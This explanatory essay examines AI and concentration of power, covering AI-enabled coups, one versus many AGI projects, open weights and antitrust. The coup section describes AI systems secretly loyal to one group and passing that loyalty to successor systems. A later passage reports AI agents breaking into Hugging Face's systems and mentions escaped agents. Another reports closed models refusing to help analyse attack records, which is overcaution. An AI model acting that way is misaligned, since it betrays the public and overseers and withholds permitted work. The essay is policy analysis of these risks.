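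Researchers also disagree about whether the resource curse harms democracy. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) followed individual countries over many decades and found that oil didn't generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that oil did have this effect, but only from the late 1970s, after governments had taken over the industry from foreign companies and started to keep most of the profits. If they are right, AI's effect on democracy may depend on who collects the profits. A government that owned the AI industry would be more like a modern oil state than a government that taxed many competing companies would be.

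### Taking power with fewer people

So far the erosion has been gradual and perhaps legal. A power grab is the illegitimate seizure of control over a government or other major institution by a person or small group. 80,000 Hours notes that mature democracies almost never suffer coups. One reason is that citizens can resist and soldiers and police can hold back, as they did in South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. A commander later testified that Yoon had told him to have the lawmakers dragged out. The soldiers held back, and the lawmakers voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it gave some of the credit to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

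In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this protection. A plotter has always had to persuade many people to help and many more to stand aside, and any of them might refuse or reveal the plot. If AI did most of the work of an army and a civil service, the plotter would need far fewer people. They see three main ways this could happen.

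In the simplest case, a military adopts AI systems that obey whoever is at the top. This would be a natural design, because armies value obedience. But human soldiers also have a duty to refuse illegal orders, and AI systems with no such limit would have carried out the orders that Yoon's soldiers would not. The flaw would be in the chain of command, so everyone could know about it and still accept it.

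An AI system might also be secretly loyal to one person or group, serving their interests while appearing to behave normally. Senior staff at AI companies are best placed to create such a system. 80,000 Hours adds that these systems could pass their loyalty on to later ones they helped build. Nobody has shown that a hidden loyalty could survive serious testing by an army. The closest known case, in which Grok looked up Musk's opinions, was much cruder and easy to spot.

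The remaining route is exclusive access to AI much better than everyone else's, which would give a leader or company the equivalent of a large staff of expert strategists and hackers whom nobody outside could question. Anthropic already has models that it hasn't released, so some difference in access is normal. That difference would become dangerous if it were very large and a few people could use the best system without anyone checking their requests.

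These routes are less plausible if a country's armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, or if people still operate most of the weapons. 80,000 Hours treats a successful coup as only a possible step towards extreme concentration of power, because even the most powerful government doesn't make all of the world's important decisions. But a coup might not need many troops to start. In several past coups, a few battalions were enough because they persuaded the rest of the army not to intervene.

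### What citizens would still have

People without jobs can still vote and go to court, so their political influence does not depend only on their usefulness to the economy. Pensioners are the best evidence of this. Few of them have jobs and almost none could fight, yet democratic governments try hard to protect their pensions because they vote in large numbers.

A vote or a court ruling has force, though, only if the people who run the state respect it. When a judge suspended the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic in 2026, she relied on officials to obey her. If AI did those officials' jobs, the effect of such a ruling would depend largely on whether the AI followed the courts or the minister. Engineers could build it to follow the courts, and judges might then have more power than they do now, since the software wouldn't delay carrying out their rulings. The design of government AI therefore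 matters at least as much to democracy as the number of people with jobs.

Competition within the elite could also help citizens keep some power. Rival politicians need votes even if employers no longer need workers, and in the 2026 midterms two factions of the AI industry paid for opposing campaigns. But this competition helps citizens only while elections decide who governs. If elections stopped doing so, rivals might compete for AI and compute instead of public support.

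Citizens will also have AI. A local newspaper could use an open-weight model to read ten thousand pages of government contracts, and a tenant could use one to prepare a lawsuit. But Amodei doubts that people could defend themselves against a state unless their AI were as powerful as the state's. A more basic limit is that AI can help workers organise a strike, but withholding their labour won't put pressure on an employer who can replace them.

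AI may spread slowly. Drago and Laine list regulation, unions and sceptical managers among the obstacles, and expect robots to spread more slowly than office software. Amodei agrees that some companies will need years to adopt AI but thinks this only buys time, partly because start-ups that use AI from the beginning could displace them. People might also keep the jobs in which their disadvantage is smallest, as the theory of comparative advantage predicts. Amodei replies that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even small transaction costs could make them not worth employing, and that wages could be very low even for those who keep their jobs.

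### How much rulers still need people

Governments still need taxpayers. In the 2024 financial year, the US government got about 84% of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes and about 11% from corporate income tax. Drago and Laine suggest watching these proportions, and expect the intelligence curse to take hold as rich countries' revenue comes to resemble that of oil states. By this measure, the United States had barely started. (Income tax includes tax on capital gains, so the figures slightly exaggerate the importance of workers.)

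Early evidence pointed to job losses among young workers but not to a general collapse. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations were mostly unaffected. In October 2025 the Yale Budget Lab found no discernible disruption to the overall labour market since the release of ChatGPT. Amodei also thought in early 2026 that AI was probably not yet displacing jobs, although he had predicted that it could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Businesses have bought far more AI agents since those two studies, so the effect could be much larger now.

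Armies still need people, even where machines do much of the fighting. Ukraine relies heavily on drones, but it lowered the age of conscription from 27 to 25 in 2024 because it was short of soldiers. Its government also still has to listen to its citizens. When parliament curbed two anti-corruption agencies in July 2025, thousands of people protested despite the war, and parliament reversed the change within ten days. Pressure from the European Union, which Ukraine depends on for money, probably helped. In the United States, the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about fully autonomous weapons, so the military wanted at least the option of using them.

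Surveillance has advanced furthest and is the part of Premise 4 with the best evidence. Facial recognition seems to have reduced unrest in parts of China while the country's economy still depended on its workers. This matches the row of the table in which surveillance alone removes rulers' motive to concede. The claim that rulers will stop needing workers, taxpayers and soldiers is still a forecast.

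If that forecast comes true, workers may get little warning from their wages. Kulveit and colleagues reproduce a simplified version of a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI takes over one task after another. Wages rise at first, because people become more productive at the tasks that remain, and then collapse before AI can do everything. Workers in such an economy could earn more than ever shortly before losing most of their bargaining power.

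## Is powerful AI safer in few hands or in many?

One response to the risk that AI leaves citizens without leverage is to put powerful AI in more people's hands. But a model that helps a newspaper investigate a minister might also help a terrorist make a virus, and ten companies racing each other may take risks that one company would avoid. Restricting the best AI to a few organisations reduces those dangers but gives those organisations more power over everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of merging all AGI work into one project, which could reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety but make it easier for a few people to take control. Competition law, limits on governments and schemes for sharing AI all face this trade-off.

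### Why few hands might be safer

Some harms need only one malicious or careless person. In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon. Defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine programme. If a thousand organisations had such a model, everyone's safety would depend on the least careful of them.

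A small number of developers is also easier to guard and supervise. A regulator could put inspectors in five companies but not in five thousand. And with fewer competitors, each developer has less to lose by slowing down. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. They wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone (full text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the labs agree that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but none can risk going first.

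### Why many hands might be safer

Taking control of a country through its AI is easier if there is only one system to take over. When there are several, competing developers have the skill to spot a hidden loyalty in a rival's model and a commercial reason to publicise it. Users who dislike one company's rules can also switch to another.

The summer of 2026 showed how quickly access to AI models can come to depend on a few officials. Anthropic and OpenAI had been deciding for themselves who could use their most powerful cybersecurity models. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites sources who say that in July the administration began to dictate which organisations could use the newest frontier models. A White House official denied that it approves companies' releases. Fortune reports that export controls also led to the suspension of Anthropic's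 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for weeks. The officials may have had good security reasons, but customers who relied on those models had no say. A company running an open-weight model on its own computers could have kept using it.

Hugging Face had a similar problem that month, after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its staff wanted AI to help analyse the records of the attack, but the commercial closed models refused because the material looked dangerous, under a rule meant to stop attackers. The staff used open models instead, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

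### When rivals can stop the harm

Whether spreading AI makes people safer depends largely on whether other people with AI can stop the harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that someone inside any given project will try to misuse its AI. Someone who tries to seize the country succeeds half the time if nobody else has comparable AI, but only one time in twenty if four rival projects do. Someone who tries to start a pandemic succeeds half the time in either case, because the rivals can't call the virus back. If the projects are independent, the overall risks are:

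| | One project | Five projects |
|---|---|---|
| Someone seizes power | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Someone starts a pandemic | 2.5% | 12% |

With five projects, attempts of both kinds are more likely, but the risk of a seizure of power halves while the risk of a pandemic rises almost fivefold. This suggests restricting the abilities that let one user do irreparable harm, and making widely available those that people need mainly to keep others from overpowering them.

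Unfortunately, the same general-purpose model may have both kinds of ability. Cyberattacks fall in between, because defenders can use AI to find and fix the weaknesses that attackers exploit, but may not fix them in time.

### One project or several

The most detailed comparison of the two options is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper, which mostly uses "western" to mean American, considers how racing, security and domestic power would change if the United States merged its AGI projects or shut down all but one.

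A merger would end the race between American companies, but that might help less than it seems to. Teams within one project could still compete, and regulation could restrain the companies without merging them. Competition also improves safety in some ways, since companies scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

Merging American AI projects into one could help or hurt the US in its race with China. Pooling chips might give the merged project a bigger lead, and so more room to pause. But bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas might slow it down, and China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan. A government that had set up a project to beat China could also find it politically hard to stop, however large its lead.

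On security, a single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but spies would try harder to get in. Critics of Forethought's analysis reply that a thief can choose the weakest of several projects. If a foreign agency had a 20% chance of breaking into a single project, three separate projects would each have to keep that chance to about 7% to be as safe overall, assuming the attempts are independent. Forethought thinks the government could protect several projects well enough, or require them to protect themselves, but admits that its authors aren't security experts.

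It is clearer that a single project would concentrate power domestically. It would have no Western rival able to expose its misconduct, and less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have worse AI. It would also be closer to the government, because the White House would not have to divide its attention among several projects. The government could require the project to sell access and submit to outside checks, but someone could reverse that policy, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive.

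Forethought's best guess is that merging the projects would do more harm than good because of this concentration of power, though it calls the question very uncertain. This guess depends partly on Forethought's view that misaligned AI (AI that pursues the wrong goals) has less than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is much more likely could reasonably prefer one project.

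One argument for that preference is that each additional project could build a system that escapes control. If no other AI could contain such a system, the danger would grow with the number of projects, as the risk of a pandemic does in the table. If well-behaved systems could contain it, several projects might be safer. A lab that found a reliable way to control its AI could also share the method, though it might not want to give competitors valuable research. Critics add that a slow, bureaucratic project would be an advantage if it gave researchers more time to work out how to control AI.

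Events since 2024 have weakened one part of Forethought's case. It thought the government could probably regulate the worst effects of competition between American companies, but the White House has since settled for its voluntary accord. However, the same government would be in charge of a merged project, and Forethought recognises that a government that regulates several companies badly may not run one project any better. A merger could also prevent public refusals like the one Anthropic gave the Pentagon, because objections might stay inside the project.

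A project shared with allies would add foreign governments as a check. In its later work on international projects, Forethought discusses a design based on Intelsat, the American-led consortium that built the first global satellite network. Under Intelsat's original agreement of 1964, the American member held about 61% of the votes but needed its partners' support for major decisions. Votes alone might not protect the partners if the United States held the only copy of the AI model. Countries that make something the project needs, such as the Netherlands with its chip-making machines, would be in a stronger position.

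### Publishing the weights

Publishing a model's weights spreads AI much more widely than having several projects does, because anyone with enough chips can then run the model. Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), signed by 25 companies and organisations on 24 July, urged the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. The government was then considering a ban on Chinese ones.

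The signatories argue that open weights create competition and let customers control their own data without being tied to one supplier. They also think relying on a few closed models is dangerous, because each becomes a single point of failure and outsiders can't detect its flaws. They admit that nobody can recall the weights after publication, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need equally good models.

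Amodei replied three days later that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models and that harmless ones are a public good. He agreed that they help competition and give customers more control. He also thought that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about his main worries, since the ban would be unlikely to apply to terrorists and an authoritarian army could still use its own models. He mainly disagreed about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, particularly in biology, and wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

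Both sides have commercial interests in this debate. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reports that none of the letter's original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Nvidia gains from any popular model that needs its chips, while cheap open models could force Anthropic to lower its prices. But interests don't explain everything, because Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed within days. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

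The two sides are closer than their argument suggests. If they disagree about whether a particular model helps attackers more than defenders, testers could try to find out before the developer publishes the weights. But *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the government planned to leave open models out of its voluntary reviews. Exempting open models is strange, because nobody can withdraw them if a problem turns up after release, as a company can with a closed model. The exemption would matter less if open models always stayed some months behind closed ones, since governments would then get an early warning from tests of the closed models. Even then, those months might be enough to fix software but not to stockpile a vaccine.

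A government that wants to restrict open models has limited means of doing so. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. By November the Trump administration was considering a milder measure, requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The measure was meant to discourage reliance on those models without angering the industry or Beijing.

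Open weights also leave the ownership of chips and data centres as it was. Some of the largest open models have about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up a terabyte, which fills the memory of about eight high-end data-centre chips. A hospital that downloads such a model no longer depends on the lab that made it, but it still has to buy the chips or rent them from a cloud company. Many companies compete to host open models, so the hospital has a choice of landlord, but most of them need chips from Nvidia. (Public compute could reduce this dependence.)

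In *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) criticises both July letters for a similar reason. Scott expects them to lead to a two-tier arrangement, in which open models spread AI through the whole economy while the few companies at the frontier help write the rules that are supposed to restrain them. This is a fair objection to treating open weights as a complete remedy, but a weaker objection to publishing them, since the hospital is still better off with one kind of dependence than two. Concentrated ownership of chips also helps regulators, because chips are among the few things they can still control after the weights are public.

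### Ownership, access, authority and inspection

AI can be concentrated or spread in at least four independent ways, though arguments about whether to concentrate it often treat them as one. Ownership determines who profits from a model and the computers it runs on. Access determines who can use the model. Authority is the right to decide what to train, what to release and what the AI may do. The power to inspect lets people find out what a model can do and how its owners are using it.

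| Arrangement | Who owns it | Who can use it | Who decides | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed commercial model | A company's shareholders | Customers | The company, under some government pressure | The company and evaluators it admits |
| Open-weight model | The developer, with chips in other hands | Anyone with enough chips | Each user, after release | Anyone, though usually not its training data |
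| Secret state project | The state | Project staff and chosen agencies | A few officials | Almost nobody outside |

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how a government could restrict access to AGI and still divide authority over it. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but considers how to make such a project safer if it happens. Only the project would build AGI, and the public wouldn't have the weights. But Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or block major decisions.

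Suppose the project's director wants to train a much more powerful model. The technical teams would first have to report any dangerous abilities in the current model to the board, the internal auditors and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe. The director would then have to make a positive case that the next stage was safe, and the board could refuse permission. Technical staff could also trigger an emergency pause. A researcher who disagreed with their managers could raise the objection anonymously through a representative.

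This arrangement would keep a dangerous model away from terrorists without letting the director decide everything alone. But a hospital or newspaper that needed the model would still depend on the project for access, and voters would learn little, because the auditors would report within a secret project. The board might come to rely on the project's own AI for advice, as the council does in the story about Apex AI, or a president might replace the board's members with loyalists.

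To spread access as well, Forethought suggests that a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models almost as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several companies could develop AI independently but need a central body's approval before training anything much more capable. Some critics think rules that strict would amount to centralisation anyway. The rules would concentrate authority over training, but the regulator could only refuse training runs. It wouldn't own the companies' models or be able to use them to take over the government.

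### Concentration that people can undo

Some concentration is harmless or even useful. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, are allowed to keep the smallpox virus, and the World Health Organization inspects both. Few people would feel freer if more laboratories had it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that neither concentrating AI nor spreading it is automatically safe. They think it matters more whether those in control are accountable, whether others can challenge their decisions, and whether society can reverse the arrangement.

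By that standard, a temporary monopoly on a dangerous ability might be acceptable. Congress could authorise a project for two years, require independent inspections and let the project's powers expire unless both houses voted to renew them. Handing power back has some precedent, since the US Army gave up the atomic bomb programme after the Second World War.

But the army couldn't use the bomb to write its legal arguments, monitor its critics or replace the officials who might enforce the law. A project with far better AI than anyone else might be able to use it for all three. 80,000 Hours warns that extreme concentration of power would probably reinforce itself, and that people in authority could simply remove safeguards that became inconvenient. Congress could therefore approve an arrangement it was able to reverse at first, then find two years later that it no longer could, even if the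 law hadn't changed.

An expiry date on a project's powers is useful only if someone can enforce it. Congress would have a better chance of enforcing it if it kept control of something the project still needed, such as money, electricity or new chips, and if its members could get advice from AI that the project didn't supply.

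## Can competition law limit the power of AI companies?

Most democracies already have laws that can keep an industry in several hands. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, gives public authorities and courts four main tools:

- They can block a merger or takeover, usually before it happens.
- They can punish a dominant company for abuse, such as paying customers not to use a rival.
- They can make it give rivals access to something they need, or make its products work with theirs (interoperability).
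- They can break it up by ordering it to sell part of its business.

Size alone is generally legal. If Halden won 90% of the market for AI models because its model was better, American courts would let it keep that share and charge whatever customers would pay. But it could break the law if it protected that position unfairly, for example by making hospitals promise not to buy from anyone else.

### Prices, innovation and power

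How authorities use these tools depends on what they think competition is for. According to Carvalho, they have mainly tried to keep prices low and quality high for consumers since the 1970s and 1980s, when the views of Chicago School economists and lawyers prevailed. Other economists care more about innovation. They accept that a company needs some hope of market power to make inventing worthwhile, but think that a company too far ahead has less reason to keep improving and may hold back everyone else.

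The oldest aim of American competition law is to limit private power. Senator John Sherman, the main author of the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, compared the heads of the large industrial combinations to kings. If Americans wouldn't accept a king in politics, he argued, "we should not endure a king over the production, transportation, and sale" of the necessities of life.

Suppose Halden wants to buy the country's largest maker of hospital software and promises not to raise prices for ten years. An authority that cares only about prices might approve. One that cares about innovation would ask whether other AI labs could still sell to hospitals. Sherman would probably have objected to one company running so much of the country's health care, even at low prices.

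Carvalho thinks AI calls for a return to Sherman's aim, because a merger between frontier labs might threaten democracy. By contrast, when T-Mobile and Sprint merged in 2020, the number of big American mobile networks fell from four to three, which might have raised phone bills but could hardly have threatened democracy.

Power is harder to measure than price, so an official with a broad duty to limit it could target companies that had annoyed the president and leave his friends alone. Clear measures of concentration would make such selective enforcement harder.

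### The index and the merger rules

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares. It runs from nearly 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Four companies with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest merge, the sum becomes 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400.

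Under American guidelines from 2023, regulators presume that a merger is illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points, although the companies can try to rebut this. The previous guidelines, from 2010, set the limits at 2,500 and 200, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The merger in the example exceeds both pairs of limits. The National Law Review describes another trigger for the presumption, a combined market share of more than 30%, but this merger falls just short of it.

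The Trump administration kept the 2023 merger guidelines, though The Global Legal Post calls its approach "deal-friendly". Reason's *Meet the New FTC—Same as the Old FTC* argues that the guidelines abandon consumer welfare for an outdated concern with market shares. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Congressional Research Service points out that some lower courts still focus on economic welfare.

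Merger rules also don't stop companies from gaining market share without merging. By Menlo's estimates of business spending on AI models, the index rose from about 2,800 in 2025 to about 4,100 in September 2026 without any merger among the leaders. The index also depends heavily on how the market is defined. Open-weight models process most of the tokens on OpenRouter but account for only about a quarter of the spending, so a lab defending a merger would want the authority to measure market share by tokens.

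### Control without market share

Carvalho argues that authorities should also measure how much of the economy one person or organisation controls. In his example, an investor buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51% of ten companies worth $1 billion each. A majority stake gives control at every level, but the investor's claim on the profits shrinks on the way down:

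| Level | Combined value | Investor's share of the value | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | $100 billion | 51% | $51 billion |
| Ten companies | $100 billion | 51% × 51% = 26.01% | $26.01 billion |
| A hundred companies | $100 billion | 51% × 51% × 51% = 13.27% | $13.27 billion |
| **Total** | **$300 billion** | **30.1%** | **$90.28 billion** |

The sum is right, but it probably counts some value twice. If the first company's $100 billion includes its $51 billion of shares in the next ten, and the same is true one level down, the pyramid contains only $198 billion of separate value. The investor would then control all of it with $51 billion, or about 26%, so control would be less lopsided than Carvalho's figures suggest.

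If all 111 companies are in different markets, none of these purchases changes the index in any market. Carvalho suggests mapping who owns and supplies whom, to find the firms on which many others depend. Researchers can make such a map, but courts have no agreed threshold for how central a company may become. Until one exists, the map will probably be more useful for choosing which mergers to investigate than for blocking them.

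Investors can also influence a company without owning a majority of it. In January 2025 the FTC's staff published a study of three partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion. In return they received a share of revenue, consultation rights and some exclusivity, and the labs had to spend much of the money on their partners' cloud services. The staff worried that labs would find it expensive to change suppliers, that the cloud companies would see the labs' secrets, and that other developers could run short of compute.

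A cloud company in this position can profit whichever lab does best. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that cloud owners gain from every developer's growing need for compute and can afford losses in the meantime. In the Financial Times' *AI poses a new antitrust problem*, a former FTC official writes that cloud companies are taking "controlling stakes". That seems too strong for Microsoft, which held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, although OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

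In its study, the FTC accused nobody of breaking the law and ordered no changes. Its 2026 investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic concern their escaped agents. The White House has also discouraged intervention. In March 2026 one of its economic officials, Ryan Baasch, said that concentration in AI didn't seem to be a problem, since the country had at least five frontier labs that kept overtaking one another (Bloomberg Law, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026).

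### Cases against older monopolies

The most important court order so far concerns Google's search engine. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly, partly by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default. The government asked the judge to make Google sell its Chrome browser and, until March 2025, its stakes in AI companies too.

In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta refused to break Google up, partly because chatbots had begun to compete with search. He instead barred Google from making exclusive deals for its search engine and its Gemini assistant, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Google therefore can't pay a phone maker to carry Gemini and shut out ChatGPT. Both sides appealed in early 2026, so the remedy may still change.

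The European Union and Britain have laws that set rules for the largest digital companies in advance, so that authorities needn't prove a new abuse each time. The EU's Digital Markets Act covers a list of services that includes search engines, phone operating systems and cloud computing. Chatbots aren't on the list as a separate category, so the European Commission has approached AI through services that are. In November 2025 it began investigating whether the act should cover Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. In January 2026 it started to specify how Google must open Android features to rival AI assistants and share search data.

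Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, under a similar law passed in 2024. The CMA can now impose rules on Google's AI-generated search summaries, but it left the Gemini assistant out of the designation for the time being. In January 2026 it proposed letting publishers keep their articles out of the summaries. It had earlier examined the partnerships that the FTC studied and decided that none qualified for a full merger investigation.

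European merger policy is also changing, in a direction that big companies may like. The Commission's draft guidelines give more weight to the efficiencies a merger could bring (Law360, *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*). In September 2026, the Commission still planned to finish the guidelines by the end of the year (Law360, *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*).

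These cases mostly concern companies that were dominant before the AI boom. That focus makes sense if the main danger is that these companies will use their old monopolies to win the AI market, as Tom Wheeler, a former American telecoms regulator, argues in Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic receive most of what businesses spend on models, and they have no old monopoly to abuse.

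### Access or separation

A competition authority could try to stop a leading lab from using its model to take over its customers' markets. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* that whoever controls the infrastructure behind AI applications will determine who gets to build them. Under the mildest remedy, Halden would have to sell its model to other makers of hospital software on the same terms as to its own software division. This would also limit the hold-up problem, because Halden couldn't raise prices only for a customer that depended on it.

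Equal terms are hard to enforce when the product is an AI model. Halden could give a competitor a slightly worse version, and Carvalho notes that customers might struggle to prove that someone had handicapped their AI. Separating companies that build models from those that build applications would remove the motive, since Halden would have no reason to favour a hospital software company if it couldn't own one. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a set of proposals for Congress, calls for utility-style regulation and a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banks from investment banks. But separation could also make products worse, since a company that builds both models and applications can adjust each to suit the other.

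### Takeovers after a crash

Authorities may find it hardest to block mergers when the mergers matter most. Wheeler fears a wave of takeovers after an AI bust and wants regulators to act beforehand. American railways consolidated in this way after the panic of 1873. Bankrupt lines merged into larger systems, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

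American merger law has an exception for failing companies. If a lab is about to close, can't reorganise and has no other buyer that would harm competition less, a dominant rival may be able to buy it even though the deal would sharply increase market concentration. The reasoning is that the lab would stop competing anyway. In a crash, several labs could qualify at once, and the only bidders with cash might be the biggest cloud companies. Officials may welcome such a buyer because the sale spares them a bailout. In 2008 American regulators helped JPMorgan Chase take over two failing competitors, Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual.

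Authorities could prepare for an AI lab's failure by deciding early which buyers they would refuse and by looking for others. For example, a group of smaller companies might buy the lab's models while another buyer took its data centres. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* urges governments to plan now to resist demands to rescue large technology companies. Both kinds of planning assume that officials will follow through in a crisis. Authorities also need to watch for takeovers that don't look like mergers. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and licensed its models without buying the company.

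### Scale, China and slow courts

Scale saves money in AI. A lab pays for a training run once, however many customers it has, so two labs that train similar models spend more than one would. Researchers also need large computing clusters for their experiments. These are good reasons not to split a lab in half, but much weaker reasons to let it buy its customers or its main rival. Customers also benefit from the duplication, because two labs have to compete on price.

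The same distinction is useful in judging the fear that break-ups would help China. Dividing an American lab's researchers and chips between two new companies could well slow its frontier research. Making a cloud company sell its shares in a lab would leave the researchers and chips where they were, although the lab might find it harder to raise money. Carvalho accepts that competition policy mustn't stifle innovation or penalise success, but also thinks competition between different approaches helps a country develop.

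The courts' slowness is a more serious problem. Baer and Wheeler argue in *Too little, too late* that cases brought after the damage is done can't keep up with technology markets. The government sued Google in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, and was still arguing about the remedy in 2026. If a case against an AI lab took as long, the order might apply to a model nobody used any more. Rules set in advance are faster once they apply to a company, but legislators can fail to anticipate the next important product, as they did with the EU's list of services.

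### May competitors agree to slow down?

Competition law could also get in the way of safety. Labs may want to warn each other about dangers, or agree to slow down when none of them dares to do so alone. American courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit what they sell without asking about the benefits. They judge most other kinds of cooperation by the "rule of reason", which compares the good and bad effects on competition. Roughly, the legal risks look like this:

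| What the labs do together | How it could harm competition | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about an attack or a flaw | They might also share business secrets | Low |
| Test each other's unreleased models | Each learns what the other is about to sell | Moderate |
| Write a common safety standard | Small rivals might be unable to afford it | Moderate |
| Agree to delay more capable models | Customers get worse products than they otherwise would | High |

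Uncertainty about antitrust law seems to discourage even some of the less risky cooperation between AI labs. Just Security reports that lab employees often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a main reason they don't cooperate more. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on sale, and Lawfare suggests they may have done so because they feared regulators. The FTC and the Justice Department had added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The agencies began an inquiry into replacing the guidelines in February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

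That September, legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to coordinate the pace of development, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). On 12 September Amodei proposed an industry-wide slowdown and asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day, although Altman thought the labs could start without a waiver.

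Within a week, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots had sued, claiming that the slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They will have to prove that the executives made an agreement, and praising a competitor's essay isn't obviously one. But the lawsuit shows that the lawyers' worries had some basis.

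Congress was already considering antitrust exemptions. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced in July, would protect companies that share information or make agreements in good faith, if their only purpose is to reduce certain AI security risks. These include hidden backdoors and tampering with training data, so the bill looks better suited to security work than to a general slowdown. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would make companies prove their good faith and keep price-fixing, market-sharing and boycotts illegal. Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

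Many people distrust the labs' motives. Ferguson, the FTC's chair, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration dismissed the request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Yet a slowdown that bound only the leaders would let everyone else catch up. The suspicion makes more sense if the leaders also get to write safety standards that newcomers must meet.

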